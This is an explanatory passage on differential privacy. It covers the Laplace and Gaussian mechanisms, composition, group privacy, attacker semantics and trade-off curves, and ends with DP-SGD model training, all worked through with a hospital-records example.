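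When δ is positive, the definition also has to cover sets of outputs, not only single ones. A mechanism could publish the entire dataset with a random serial number between one and a million attached. Each exact output would have a probability of only one in a million, so the mechanism would pass an output-by-output check with δ = 10⁻⁶. It correctly fails when the check is applied to the set of all outputs that contain Elena's record.

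### Gaussian noise

The hospital could use noise from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution instead, but then it needs a positive δ. A Gaussian curve falls faster and faster as it moves away from its centre. If the hospital publishes a count that is t patients above the true figure, the ratio between the two worlds is

e^((2t + 1) / 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This grows with t without limit, so no ε covers every possible output. Large ratios need extreme values of the noise, though, and those are so rare that a small δ can cover them.

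Steinke gives the exact δ for any ε when the statistic has sensitivity Δ:

δ = Q(εσ/Δ − Δ/2σ) − e^ε · Q(εσ/Δ + Δ/2σ)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is greater than z. If the hospital gives its Gaussian noise the same standard deviation as the Laplace noise above, 2.8 patients, then ε = 0.5 gives δ ≈ 0.016. That is 160 times 1/n, which is far too large. To get δ down to 10⁻⁶ at the same ε, the hospital has to raise σ to about 8.1. For a single count, Gaussian noise needs nearly three times the standard deviation of Laplace noise and still gives a weaker guarantee. Gaussian noise has the advantage when the hospital publishes many numbers.

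Gaussian noise also does much less harm when it fails than the mechanism that publishes a random record. With σ = 8.1, the noise is more than five standard deviations above zero about once in 3.5 million runs. At five standard deviations, the ratio is about 1.9 instead of the permitted 1.65, so the attacker gains slightly more evidence than ε allows but still doesn't see a patient's record. The values of ε and δ don't distinguish between these kinds of failure, so it helps to know which mechanism produced them.

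### Post-processing: nothing done afterwards weakens the guarantee

Suppose the hospital's mechanism produces a noisy count of 1,996.3. The hospital can round it to 1,996, a journalist can divide it by the population of the city, and an insurer can combine it with all its own files. None of this weakens the guarantee, as long as nobody uses the patient records again.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let g be any function that someone applies to the output of M, and let S be any set of results. Let T be the set of all outputs of M that g turns into something in S. Then

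Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step applies the definition to T, which is valid because the definition holds for every set. If g is randomized, the argument holds for each of its possible random choices, and so for their average.

If a model's training algorithm is differentially private, the guarantee therefore also covers every answer the model gives and anything an attacker computes from its weights. But the original proof no longer applies if the hospital uses the patient records again, for example by generating ten noisy counts and publishing the one closest to the truth.

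### Composition: privacy losses add up

A data holder rarely publishes only one statistic, and two exact totals can reveal one person's data, as they did with the professor's salary. In Steinke's example, an employer who pays for staff health insurance sees the number of employees in cancer treatment go up by one on the day someone new starts. If the insurer adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count, the difference between two counts has noise with a standard deviation of 4, which hides a change of 1 fairly well.

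The protection weakens as a question is repeated, though, and any sound privacy measure has to reflect this. If the employer could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, the noise would shrink to a standard deviation of 0.28, and rounding the average would give the exact count more than nine times out of ten.

*Basic composition* describes how fast this happens. If one mechanism has ε₁ and another has ε₂, and their random choices are independent, then the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities. The ratios multiply as well:

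e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

So the epsilons add up, and the deltas do too. The employer's 100 questions would have a total ε of 50, which gives no meaningful protection.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this remains true when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The limit on the second mechanism's ratio holds for every possible first answer, so it doesn't matter how the analyst uses that answer. A data holder can therefore set a total ε in advance as a *privacy budget*, subtract the ε of each answer and stop when the budget runs out.

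Differential privacy guarantees also compose across organisations. If two hospitals that share some patients each publish statistics with the same ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε, even if neither hospital knows what the other has published. Removing names doesn't have this property, since two files that each look anonymous can identify people when combined. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* calls composition the crucial property that made differential privacy successful, because the greatest threat to privacy comes from combining pieces of information.

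### Why 100 releases cost less than 100 times as much

Adding up the epsilons is the best possible rule when δ = 0, but it is very pessimistic. Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts, each with Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives each count ε = 0.1. Basic composition gives a total ε of 10. The privacy loss reaches 10 only if all 100 noisy counts favour the same world as strongly as possible. In the worst case for Elena, where her record adds 1 to every count, this requires all 100 noise values to be positive. Steinke points out that the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

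In a typical run, some counts make it look more likely that Elena is in the data and others make it look less likely, so they partly cancel out. The *privacy loss* of a count is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with Elena in the data and its probability without her. It lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and its average is at most ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Over 100 independent counts, the total has an average of at most 0.5 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1 × √100 = 1. A total near 10 would be more than nine standard deviations above the average.

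The hospital can therefore quote a much smaller ε if it accepts a small δ to cover unlucky runs. This is *advanced composition*. For k releases that each have a pure guarantee of ε₀,

ε = ½kε₀² + ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ))

With k = 100, ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8. The square-root term dominates when ε₀ is small, so *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) summarises the result as ε growing only with the square root of the number of stages.

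The table compares the two rules for Laplace noise with the exact formula above for Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 14.1 patients per count. Basic composition has δ = 0, and the other two columns have δ = 10⁻⁶ for the whole set of releases.

| Number of releases | Basic composition | Advanced composition | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
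| 10 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Basic composition gives the lower figure for up to 30 releases here, and the data holder may quote whichever figure is lower. Gaussian noise does well over many releases because the sum of independent Gaussian losses is also Gaussian, so the total can be calculated exactly instead of with a general-purpose limit.

The hospital can also start from a total budget and calculate the noise it needs. If it wants to publish 100 overlapping counts with a total ε of 0.5, Laplace noise under basic composition needs a standard deviation of 283 patients per count. For Gaussian noise, sensitivity is the most that one record can move the list of counts, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One patient can change each of the 100 counts by 1, so the sensitivity is √100 = 10 and the standard deviation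 is 10 × 8.1 = 81 patients, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

The same rules apply to model training. Lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that develops open-source differential privacy tools, describe gradient descent as a long series of averages over the dataset. If the training program adds noise to each average, the composition rule gives the total ε for all the steps, and the post-processing rule means the finished model can be published at that total ε.

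Composition can also be used to limit a person's total privacy loss over a lifetime. Suppose 10,000 databases hold the person's records, and each publishes results with the same pure guarantee. To keep the total at ε = 1 with a δ of about 10⁻¹⁴, each would need an ε of roughly 0.0012.

### Group privacy: a family gets a weaker guarantee

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but an attacker may want to know whether a family of five is in the hospital's file. Removing the family members one at a time gives a chain of six datasets, each a neighbour of the next. With δ = 0, each removal changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all five changes it by a factor of at most e^(5ε), and the guarantee for the family as a group has parameter 5ε.

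For the noisy count with ε = 0.5, the family's ε is 2.5, and the permitted ratio rises from 1.65 to 12.2. The actual ratio can reach that limit. If all five family members have the heart condition, the true count is 2,000 with them in the file and 1,995 without them, and any published count above 2,000 is 12.2 times as likely if they are in it.

When δ is positive, the total δ for a group grows faster than the group's size. Each person added to the group multiplies the existing total by e^ε and adds another δ. For five people and ε = 0.5, the total is about 17δ. Advanced composition doesn't reduce the group's ε or δ, because it relies on independent noise in each release, and here five people affect a single release.

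The weakening is necessary for useful statistics, since a hospital that replaced all its patients with healthy teenagers ought to publish a different count. The same chain argument shows how small ε can usefully be. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.0001, any two datasets of that size are at most 10,000 replacements apart, so the probabilities of any output differ by a factor of at most e. Readers could learn almost nothing about the patients from the published number. Dwork and colleagues conclude that ε has to be at least about 1/n for any useful statistic, a much weaker guarantee than the near-perfect secrecy that cryptographers expect from encryption.

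Group privacy also applies to one person with several records. If the hospital's file had one row per visit and Elena had visited five times, a guarantee of ε for each row would give her a guarantee of only 5ε. Her protection therefore depends on whether the privacy unit is a visit or a patient.

### Adding or removing a record versus replacing one

Researchers use two main versions of "neighbouring". In the *add-or-remove* version, one dataset has an extra record, so the definition hides whether Elena is in the file. In the *replacement* version, both datasets have the same number of records, and one has a different record in Elena's place, so the definition hides what her record contains but treats the total number of patients as public. The 2006 paper used replacement, and Dwork and colleagues switched to add-or-remove in their revised version.

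Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so it takes two steps along the chain. As Steinke shows, a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for adding or removing a record is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-differentially private for replacing one. The full factor of two applies to the table of patients by age group. Removing Elena lowers one entry by 1, but replacing her with a patient from an older age group lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1. The sensitivity is therefore 2, and the hospital needs noise of scale 4 to keep ε at 0.5. A single count has a sensitivity of 1 under both versions of the definition.

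In the other direction, a guarantee for replacement also covers removal with the same ε and δ if the mechanism accepts a blank record in place of a real one, as it usually does. Otherwise, the replacement guarantee may not cover removal at all. For example, a program that publishes the exact number of patients satisfies the replacement version with ε = 0, because swapping one patient for another never changes the total, but it fails the add-or-remove version for every ε, because removing a patient always changes the total.

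## Why does the guarantee hold against any attacker, and what does it assume?

The definition of differential privacy compares a mechanism's output probabilities on two datasets. It does not depend on who reads the output, what they know or how hard they try. Researchers therefore call the guarantee "worst case", but the phrase combines several separate claims. Suppose an insurer wants to find out whether Elena's record is among the hospital's 10,000.

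### What "worst case" covers

- The guarantee covers every dataset, because the inequality must hold for all neighbouring pairs D and D′. The hospital doesn't have to assume that its patients are typical or that their test results follow a bell curve.
- It covers every record, because D and D′ can differ in any one of them. Elena, with her rare disorder, gets the same ε as Frank, the textbook case. An average over patients could look excellent while her record lay exposed.
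- It covers every output, because the inequality must hold for all sets S. Apart from the allowance δ, there is no unlucky result that gives Elena away.
- It covers any amount of computing power, because of post-processing. An attack is a calculation on the published output, and the proof of the post-processing rule puts no limit on how long that calculation takes. Most encryption, by contrast, relies on problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time, so a better algorithm could break it years later.
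- It covers any side information, because the definition treats the datasets as fixed and takes probabilities only over the mechanism's random choices. The insurer can hold voter lists, newspaper archives and other hospitals' statistics, including ones that nobody has published yet.
- It covers an insurer who knows the other 9,999 records, or who wrote them. Since D and D′ can be any neighbours, the insurer could even invent 9,999 fake patients to make Elena's record stand out, and the ratio would still be at most e^ε.

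For example, an insurer who knows that 1,999 of the other patients have the heart condition would learn Elena's diagnosis from an exact count of 2,000. With ε = 0.5, a noisy count of 2,003 is only 1.65 times as likely if Elena has the condition as if she doesn't. The guarantee holds even if the insurer also knows ε, the noise formula and the source code, as long as the random numbers stay secret.

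Older defences had no such guarantee. Data holders removed names or rounded figures, tried the attacks they knew about and published if those attacks failed. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) describe years of ad hoc anonymisation followed by well-publicised failures. Besides the Netflix ratings, they list the search logs that AOL released, in which *The New York Times* identified people, and genetic studies that published only how common each gene variant was among their participants. Those frequencies were enough to work out who had taken part.

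The survey *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* covers re-identification, reconstruction and tracing (also called membership inference). With differential privacy, the hospital proves a limit on the ratio once, and that limit applies to all three kinds of attack and to any not yet invented.

### From a ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a limit on what the insurer can conclude. The odds after seeing the output are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio between the output's two probabilities. Suppose the insurer knows every other record and thinks it equally likely that Elena's is in the file or not. The odds start at 1 to 1 and can rise to at most e^ε to 1, so with δ = 0 the probability that she is in the file is at most

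e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Largest ratio | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The output can also lower the insurer's estimate from 50% to 27% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit allows near certainty, so the guarantee is very weak, although a less well-informed attacker may learn far less.

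The table relies on the assumption that the insurer's beliefs about the other 9,999 records don't depend on whether Elena's record is in the file. This is automatically true if the insurer knows all of those records. If the insurer is unsure about them, it may not be true, for example when Elena's relatives are also patients.

### Beliefs with and without Elena's record

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, found a statement that needs no such condition. They represent the insurer's side information as a probability b(x) for every possible dataset x, and these probabilities can be anything at all. When the insurer sees an output t, Bayes' rule gives updated beliefs:

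b₀(x | t) = Pr[M(x) = t] · b(x) / Σ_z Pr[M(z) = t] · b(z)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible datasets z. Now imagine that the hospital had blanked out Elena's record before running the mechanism, and that the insurer knew this. Write x₋ for the dataset x with her record blanked. The same output would then have led to these beliefs:

b₁(x | t) = Pr[M(x₋) = t] · b(x) / Σ_z Pr[M(z₋) = t] · b(z)

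Both formulas give beliefs about the real dataset, including Elena's true diagnosis. In the second case the insurer can still learn about her, but only through other people's records. Kasiviswanathan and Smith call a mechanism *semantically private* if b₀ and b₁ are close for every starting belief, every output and every person. They measure closeness by statistical difference, the largest gap between the probabilities b₀ and b₁ give to any one statement about the data.

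The proof for δ = 0 has four steps:

1. The datasets x and x₋ are neighbours, so Pr[M(x) = t] and Pr[M(x₋) = t] differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerators of b₀ and b₁ therefore also differ by at most e^ε.
2. Each denominator is a sum of such terms, so the denominators differ by at most e^ε too.
3. Dividing one by the other, b₀(x | t) and b₁(x | t) differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), for every x.
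4. The same factor applies to the probability of any statement, so the gap between the two probabilities is at most e^(2ε) − 1.

The paper states this theorem twice, with different values of ε. In the first version, an ε-differentially private mechanism has a gap of at most e^ε − 1. In the second, the same bound requires an ε/2-differentially private mechanism. The proof establishes the second version, which bounds the gap by e^(2ε) − 1 for an ε-differentially private mechanism.

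At ε = 0.1 this limit allows a gap of 22 percentage points. Above ε ≈ 0.35 it exceeds 1 and is useless, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Applying the same argument to odds gives a tighter limit. The odds on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The denominators in Bayes' rule therefore cancel, and the odds under b₀ and b₁ differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). This means the probabilities can differ by at most (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2.

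The exponent is 2ε because blanking Elena's record can make an output more likely under one candidate dataset and less likely under another. If the insurer knows all the other records, it would learn nothing about her from the imaginary second run, and only one factor of e^ε remains, as in the table above.

The converse also holds, with some loss. Suppose the gap is never more than ε/2, with ε at most 0.45. If an insurer starts out 50–50 between two neighbouring datasets that differ in Elena's record, the output can move the insurer to at most ½ + ε/2 for one and ½ − ε/2 for the other. The output's probabilities under the two datasets therefore have a ratio of at most (1 + ε) / (1 − ε), which is below e^(3ε), so the mechanism is 3ε-differentially private. Limiting what any attacker can infer from a person's participation is thus almost equivalent to differential privacy.

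With a positive δ, the statement about beliefs can fail with some probability, and the available proof needs a very small δ. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that if δ is less than (1 − e^−ε)²/n, the gap is at most e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ), except with probability 4√(nδ). For the hospital with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the failure probability could be as high as 13%. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers that limit to 0.4%, with a gap of at most 0.35. These probabilities are averages over the datasets the attacker considers plausible. No comparable result holds for every actual dataset, so the guarantee can fail for an attacker whose beliefs are badly wrong.

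### What a study can still reveal

The theorem compares the insurer's beliefs after two versions of the release, not its beliefs before and after the release, which can differ greatly. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's version of the smoking example, an insurer reads a study that links smoking to lung disease and raises premiums for smokers, including Alice.

Suppose the study was differentially private with ε = 0.01, and the insurer put Alice's risk of lung disease at 1% before the study and 15% afterwards. If the researchers had left out her record, the insurer's estimate would still have been between 14.7% and 15.3%, so Alice would have paid the higher premium even if she had refused to take part.

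Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, discuss a more troubling case, a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Training it with differential privacy would ensure that each participant had little influence on it, but anyone could still apply it to a photograph of a participant or a stranger. Tschantz and colleagues point out that people who consider such a study too dangerous gain little by declining to take part, and would have to persuade others to decline as well.

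### Why no one can promise more

Alice might prefer Dalenius's goal, under which the study would reveal nothing about her that the insurer couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor use a parable to explain why no useful release can achieve this against every attacker. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and someone publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities from a database. An attacker has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The hint and the average each reveal little alone, but an attacker who has both can work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

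The hospital's noisy count can play the same role. Suppose a former colleague of Elena's gives the insurer a note: "Round the hospital's count to the nearest hundred. If the number of hundreds is even, Elena has the heart condition." If the insurer has no idea what the count will be, even and odd are equally likely, so it learns nothing from the note alone. Then the hospital publishes 2,003, which rounds to 20 hundreds, an even number, and the insurer knows her diagnosis. The noise has a standard deviation of under 3 patients, so it has practically no chance of changing the rounded count. Leaving out Elena's record would not change it either.

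Dwork and Naor's general proof uses this trick for any secret. They turn the answers that readers will learn from the release into a string of bits r that looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the release. Each bit of the attacker's hint is 0 where the secret y and r agree and 1 where they differ. The hint looks random before the release. After it, the attacker computes r from the answers and uses it to recover y from the hint. Noise in the published answers doesn't prevent this, because error-correcting methods can recover the same r from any two sufficiently similar sets of answers. The attack also needs little computing, so limiting the attacker's computing power wouldn't help.

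Dwork and Naor describe this attacker as "arguably contrived", and few insurers will receive such a note. But a guarantee that covers all side information has to cover this note too. Encryption can meet a similar standard because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. Anyone can read a published statistic, so the attacker learns whatever the legitimate reader learns. The hospital could publish nothing useful, assume limits on what attackers know, or compare the release with one that leaves out a person's record. Dwork chose the comparison in *Differential Privacy*. She says that a harmful disclosure can still happen, but that the person's own data will not cause it and the person could not have prevented it by leaving their record out.

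### The trade-off curve

The Bayesian calculation needs the insurer's starting beliefs, which the hospital doesn't know. The guarantee can also be expressed through the insurer's two error rates alone. Let D contain Elena's record and D′ be the same file without it, and let S be the set of outputs that lead the insurer to guess that the hospital used her record. The false-alarm rate α is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the share of cases caught, one minus the missed-detection rate β, is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The definition of differential privacy then gives

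1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ

The definition also applies to the remaining outputs, those that lead to the guess "not used". With the two datasets swapped, it gives

1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ

Rearranging both inequalities for β gives the lowest missed-detection rate that any attack can reach:

β ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^−ε · (1 − δ − α)}

Dong and colleagues, who adapt this result from Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou, note that the converse also holds. If no attack on any neighbouring pair can beat this limit, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

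Of the two attacks on the million residents, attack A caught 50% of patients with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and attack B caught 5% with a rate of 0.01%. Under ε = 1 and δ = 0, no attack can catch more than 27% at a 10% false-alarm rate, or more than 0.027% at 0.01%, so the guarantee rules out both. Attack B would be possible only if ε were at least ln 500, or about 6.2.

This limit is stronger than "the attacker makes the same guess with about the same probability either way", a summary Kasiviswanathan and Smith warn against. The mechanism that publishes one random patient's full record also fits that summary, because it satisfies 1 − β ≤ α + 1/n, yet it gives the insurer a one-in-10,000 chance of catching Elena with no risk of a false alarm. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, an attack that never raises a false alarm also never catches anyone.

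The formula for β describes the worst mechanism that a given ε and δ permit, and a particular mechanism can be safer. Dong and colleagues therefore work with the whole *trade-off curve*, the lowest β that any attack can achieve at each α. A mechanism is *f-differentially private* if its curve never falls below the function f for any pair of neighbours. By a classical result in statistics, the best attack at each false-alarm rate is a likelihood ratio test, like the one that the insurer used on Elena. For Gaussian noise the curve is

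β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Telling whether Elena's record is in the file is then at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, produced a single number. Researchers can also calculate the curve exactly for Laplace noise and several other standard mechanisms, as *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains.

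The next table compares the hospital's two ways of publishing one count with ε = 0.5. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 patients gives δ = 0. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8.1 patients gives μ = 0.12 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| False-alarm rate | Most that ε = 0.5 allows an attacker to catch | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
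| 10% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 54.9% |

The Laplace mechanism reaches the limit at all four false-alarm rates. The Gaussian mechanism stays well below it at the higher rates, which can't be seen from its ε and δ. Dong and colleagues consider μ up to 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can keep both error rates at about 7%, and at μ = 6 almost no guarantee remains.

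A single Gaussian mechanism has many valid pairs of ε and δ, and together they contain the same information as the curve. Any one pair leaves out some of that information, and the loss grows as releases accumulate. Dong and colleagues show how to combine the curves of several mechanisms exactly, which no single pair of ε and δ can do. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, the combined curve of many small releases approaches a Gaussian one, whatever kind of noise each release used. This result is particularly useful for model training, which consists of thousands of small releases.

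### When patients' records are related

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy can protect people poorly when their records are related. Suppose the hospital's file includes a family of five who either all have an inherited condition or all don't, and the insurer considers the two cases equally likely. As in the group-privacy example, the ratio for the noisy count with ε = 0.5 can reach 12.2, so the insurer's probability that Elena's cousin, one of the five, has the condition can rise to 92%, compared with a limit of 62% for a single record.

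An attacker who knew the records of the other four relatives would already have known the answer, and so would learn nothing from the count. The attacker with less side information therefore learns more. For this reason, Tschantz and colleagues consider it misleading to call an attacker who knows all the other records a "strong adversary", as is usual.

Differential privacy limits how much each person's record can affect the output, and this limit requires no assumption about the data or the attacker. Several papers concluded from cases like these that differential privacy depends on an unstated assumption, either that people's records are independent or that the attacker already knows all but one of them. Tschantz and colleagues show that both sides of the dispute agree on the mathematics. One of those assumptions is needed only if "private" means that the output has only a weak statistical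 association with each person's record.

Their example has a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the output through her own answer and also through Byron's, because he inherited them. Changing her genes could therefore change the output's probabilities by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Changing only the answer recorded for Ada leaves Byron's answer alone, and the factor is at most e^ε. In the notation of causal analysis, where do(Dᵢ = d) means setting person i's recorded answer to d by intervention, as an experimenter would, the guarantee is

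Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

for every output o, every person and every population, however closely related its members are. Tschantz and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to differential privacy with δ = 0. Epidemiologists call the ratio between the two probabilities a relative risk, and they use it to measure how much a treatment or exposure changes an outcome.

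This answers the objection that the guarantee hides an assumption, but it doesn't remove the family's problem. Suppose a disease infects either all 200 patients on a ward or none of them. The noisy count will reveal which happened, even if any one patient is left out. No patient is worse off for having a record in the file, but the count still discloses whether each of them was infected.

The objection also covers the effects one person has on other people's records. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob's account and his own links does not remove their friendship, which exists only because of him. Similarly, if a patient infects her neighbour, deleting her record leaves the infection in the neighbour's record. Tschantz and colleagues suggest modelling such effects explicitly and limiting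 them too, though they concede that social processes are hard to model accurately.

The hospital can protect a family by treating the whole family as one record, though this requires more noise. Definitions that limit statistical association directly must specify which relationships between records the attacker might believe in, and they can also fail in other ways. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis by Damien Desfontaines, examines a proposed repair in which a release counts as private if someone without Elena's record could have simulated it. If correlations are strong enough to reconstruct her record from the others, publishing the whole file unchanged passes this test.

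### What the hospital has to get right

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the attacker, but it does require several about the hospital and its computers.

The data holder must be honest and competent, since it sees every raw record. Dwork and Naor describe it as "trusted and trustworthy". Differential privacy gives Elena no protection from the hospital's own staff, and the hospital might say it added noise when it did not. Randomised response does not require a trusted data holder.

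The random numbers must be unpredictable and stay secret. An insurer who learns that the noise was +3 can subtract it from 2,003 and get the exact count. If the program starts its random number generator from the time of day in seconds, the insurer can try all 86,400 possible starting points. The program must also never use the same noise for two different counts, because subtracting one published count from the other would cancel the noise. Even a good generator usually expands a short secret key into a long stream of numbers, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key. The guarantee therefore holds against unlimited computing power, strictly speaking, only if the noise is perfectly random. With a good generator, the hospital relies on the same kind of computational assumption as encryption.

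The code must carry out the mechanism that the proof describes. Besides the rounding flaw that Mironov found, OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists 2011 work by Andreas Haeberlen and colleagues on side-channel attacks, which get information from something other than the published answer. On a server that runs analysts' own programs, the insurer could submit a count that pauses for an hour whenever it reaches a patient with Elena's date of birth and the heart condition. The delay would reveal her diagnosis even though the noisy answer would reveal almost nothing.

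Finally, the data must not leak by any other route. The inequality covers only the output of M, so it doesn't help if someone steals the database or if the hospital prints the exact count in its annual report. An insurer who knows the other 9,999 records could use that count to work out whether the last patient is included in it. The inequality also doesn't cover choices that staff make after looking at the records, such as which of several models to publish, unless the privacy calculation includes them. Outsiders can test some of these assumptions, but the published number alone is no evidence for any of them.

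## How is a model trained with differential privacy?

The hospital could train its diagnostic model in the ordinary way and then add random noise to the finished weights. To choose the amount of noise, it would need a limit on how far one patient's record can move those weights. Researchers can prove such a limit for simple models such as logistic regression, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, lists methods of this kind for them. Neural networks have no useful limit, because changing a single record can alter thousands of later training steps. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) point out that noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

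*Differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD) limits each record's influence during training. It extends a 2013 algorithm for linear classifiers to neural networks and is now the standard way to train a model with differential privacy.

### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD changes ordinary gradient descent by shortening, or *clipping*, each record's gradient to a maximum length C and adding Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. In the pseudocode below, n is the number of records, T the number of steps, q the chance that a record enters a given batch, η the learning rate and σ the *noise multiplier*.

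```
start with random weights w
repeat T times:
    batch = include each of the n records with probability q
    for each record i in the batch:
        g[i] = gradient of the error on record i, at weights w
        g[i] = g[i] * min(1, C / length(g[i]))
    total = sum of all g[i]
    total = total + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every entry
    w = w - η * total / (q * n)
publish w
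```

The length of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping scales any gradient longer than C down to length C, without changing its direction, and leaves the others unchanged.

Ordinary training programs often clip too, to keep training stable, but they can clip the batch average, which wouldn't limit any one record's contribution. The last line of the loop divides by the planned batch size, q × n, because the actual size depends on whether Elena's record is in the file.

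### One step by hand

Take a model with two weights and a batch of three patients, Elena, Frank and Grace. Let C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Patient | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Frank | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Grace | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) |
| Sum | (4.3, 7.6) | | (−0.1, 0.4) |

The program now draws two noise values, say 0.7 and −1.1, and adds them to the clipped sum to get (0.6, −0.7). It divides by 3, multiplies by a learning rate of 0.1 and subtracts the result from the weights. The first weight goes down by 0.02 and the second goes up by 0.023.

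Without Elena's record, the clipped sum would have been (−0.7, −0.4), which is 1 away from (−0.1, 0.4). The sensitivity of the sum is therefore C. Without clipping, removing her record would have moved the sum by 10. Another possible record might have moved it by 1,000, so no fixed amount of noise would have been enough. Clipping caps the gradients, as the hospital capped lengths of stay.

In this example the noise is larger than the sum it hides, and it reverses the direction of the step for both weights. A larger batch fixes this problem. If 100 patients' gradients point in mostly the same direction, their clipped sum can have a length of up to 100, while the noise stays the same size.

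### What clipping distorts

Noise averages out over many steps, but clipping introduces a systematic error. The sum of the three unclipped gradients, (4.3, 7.6), would have lowered both weights, whereas the clipped sum, even before any noise, would have raised the first weight slightly. Elena's gradient was the longest because the model was most wrong about her, and clipping shortened it by nine tenths. Clipping usually has the most effect on unusual patients, whom an ordinary model would have memorised.

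Abadi and colleagues note that if the clipping threshold C is too small, the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true one, but increasing C adds more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. They suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. That median comes from the private records, so a hospital that computes it exactly uses the data in a way the guarantee doesn't cover. Later methods adjust C during training from a noisy estimate.

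The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on C. Doubling C doubles both the influence a record can have and the noise that hides it, so only their ratio, σ, enters the calculation of ε.

### Why a random batch strengthens the guarantee

The attacker doesn't know which batches contained Elena's record, and this uncertainty protects her as well. Suppose that a training step which always used her record would have a pure guarantee of ε₀. Let P(y) be the probability of an output y when her record is in the batch, and Q(y) the probability when it isn't. If the hospital has her record, the program uses it with probability q, so the output's probability is (1 − q)Q(y) + qP(y). If the hospital doesn't have it, the probability is Q(y). The ratio is

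1 − q + q · P(y)/Q(y) ≤ 1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)

With ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01, the ratio is at most 1.017, so the guarantee for the step improves from ε = 1 to ε = 0.017. Researchers call this *privacy amplification by sampling*. When the step also has a δ, sampling multiplies it by q. The hospital must keep secret which patients are in each batch, because the guarantee for that step would be only ε₀ against an attacker who knew that Elena was in batch 47.

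### Adding up thousands of steps

Elena's record shifts the model's weights, which changes every other patient's gradient at every later step. The privacy calculation can ignore this indirect effect and count only her direct contribution to each sum. It assumes the attacker sees every noisy sum, and those sums determine the weights at each step. For any particular history of noisy sums, the other patients' next gradients are the same whether or not Elena's record helped to produce that history. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for Gaussian noise.

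Abadi and colleagues found in their experiments that the best batch size was roughly the square root of the number of records. For the hospital's 10,000 patients that is 100, so q = 0.01. Suppose the hospital also chooses σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ (a tenth of 1/n), and 10,000 steps, so the program uses each record about 100 times.

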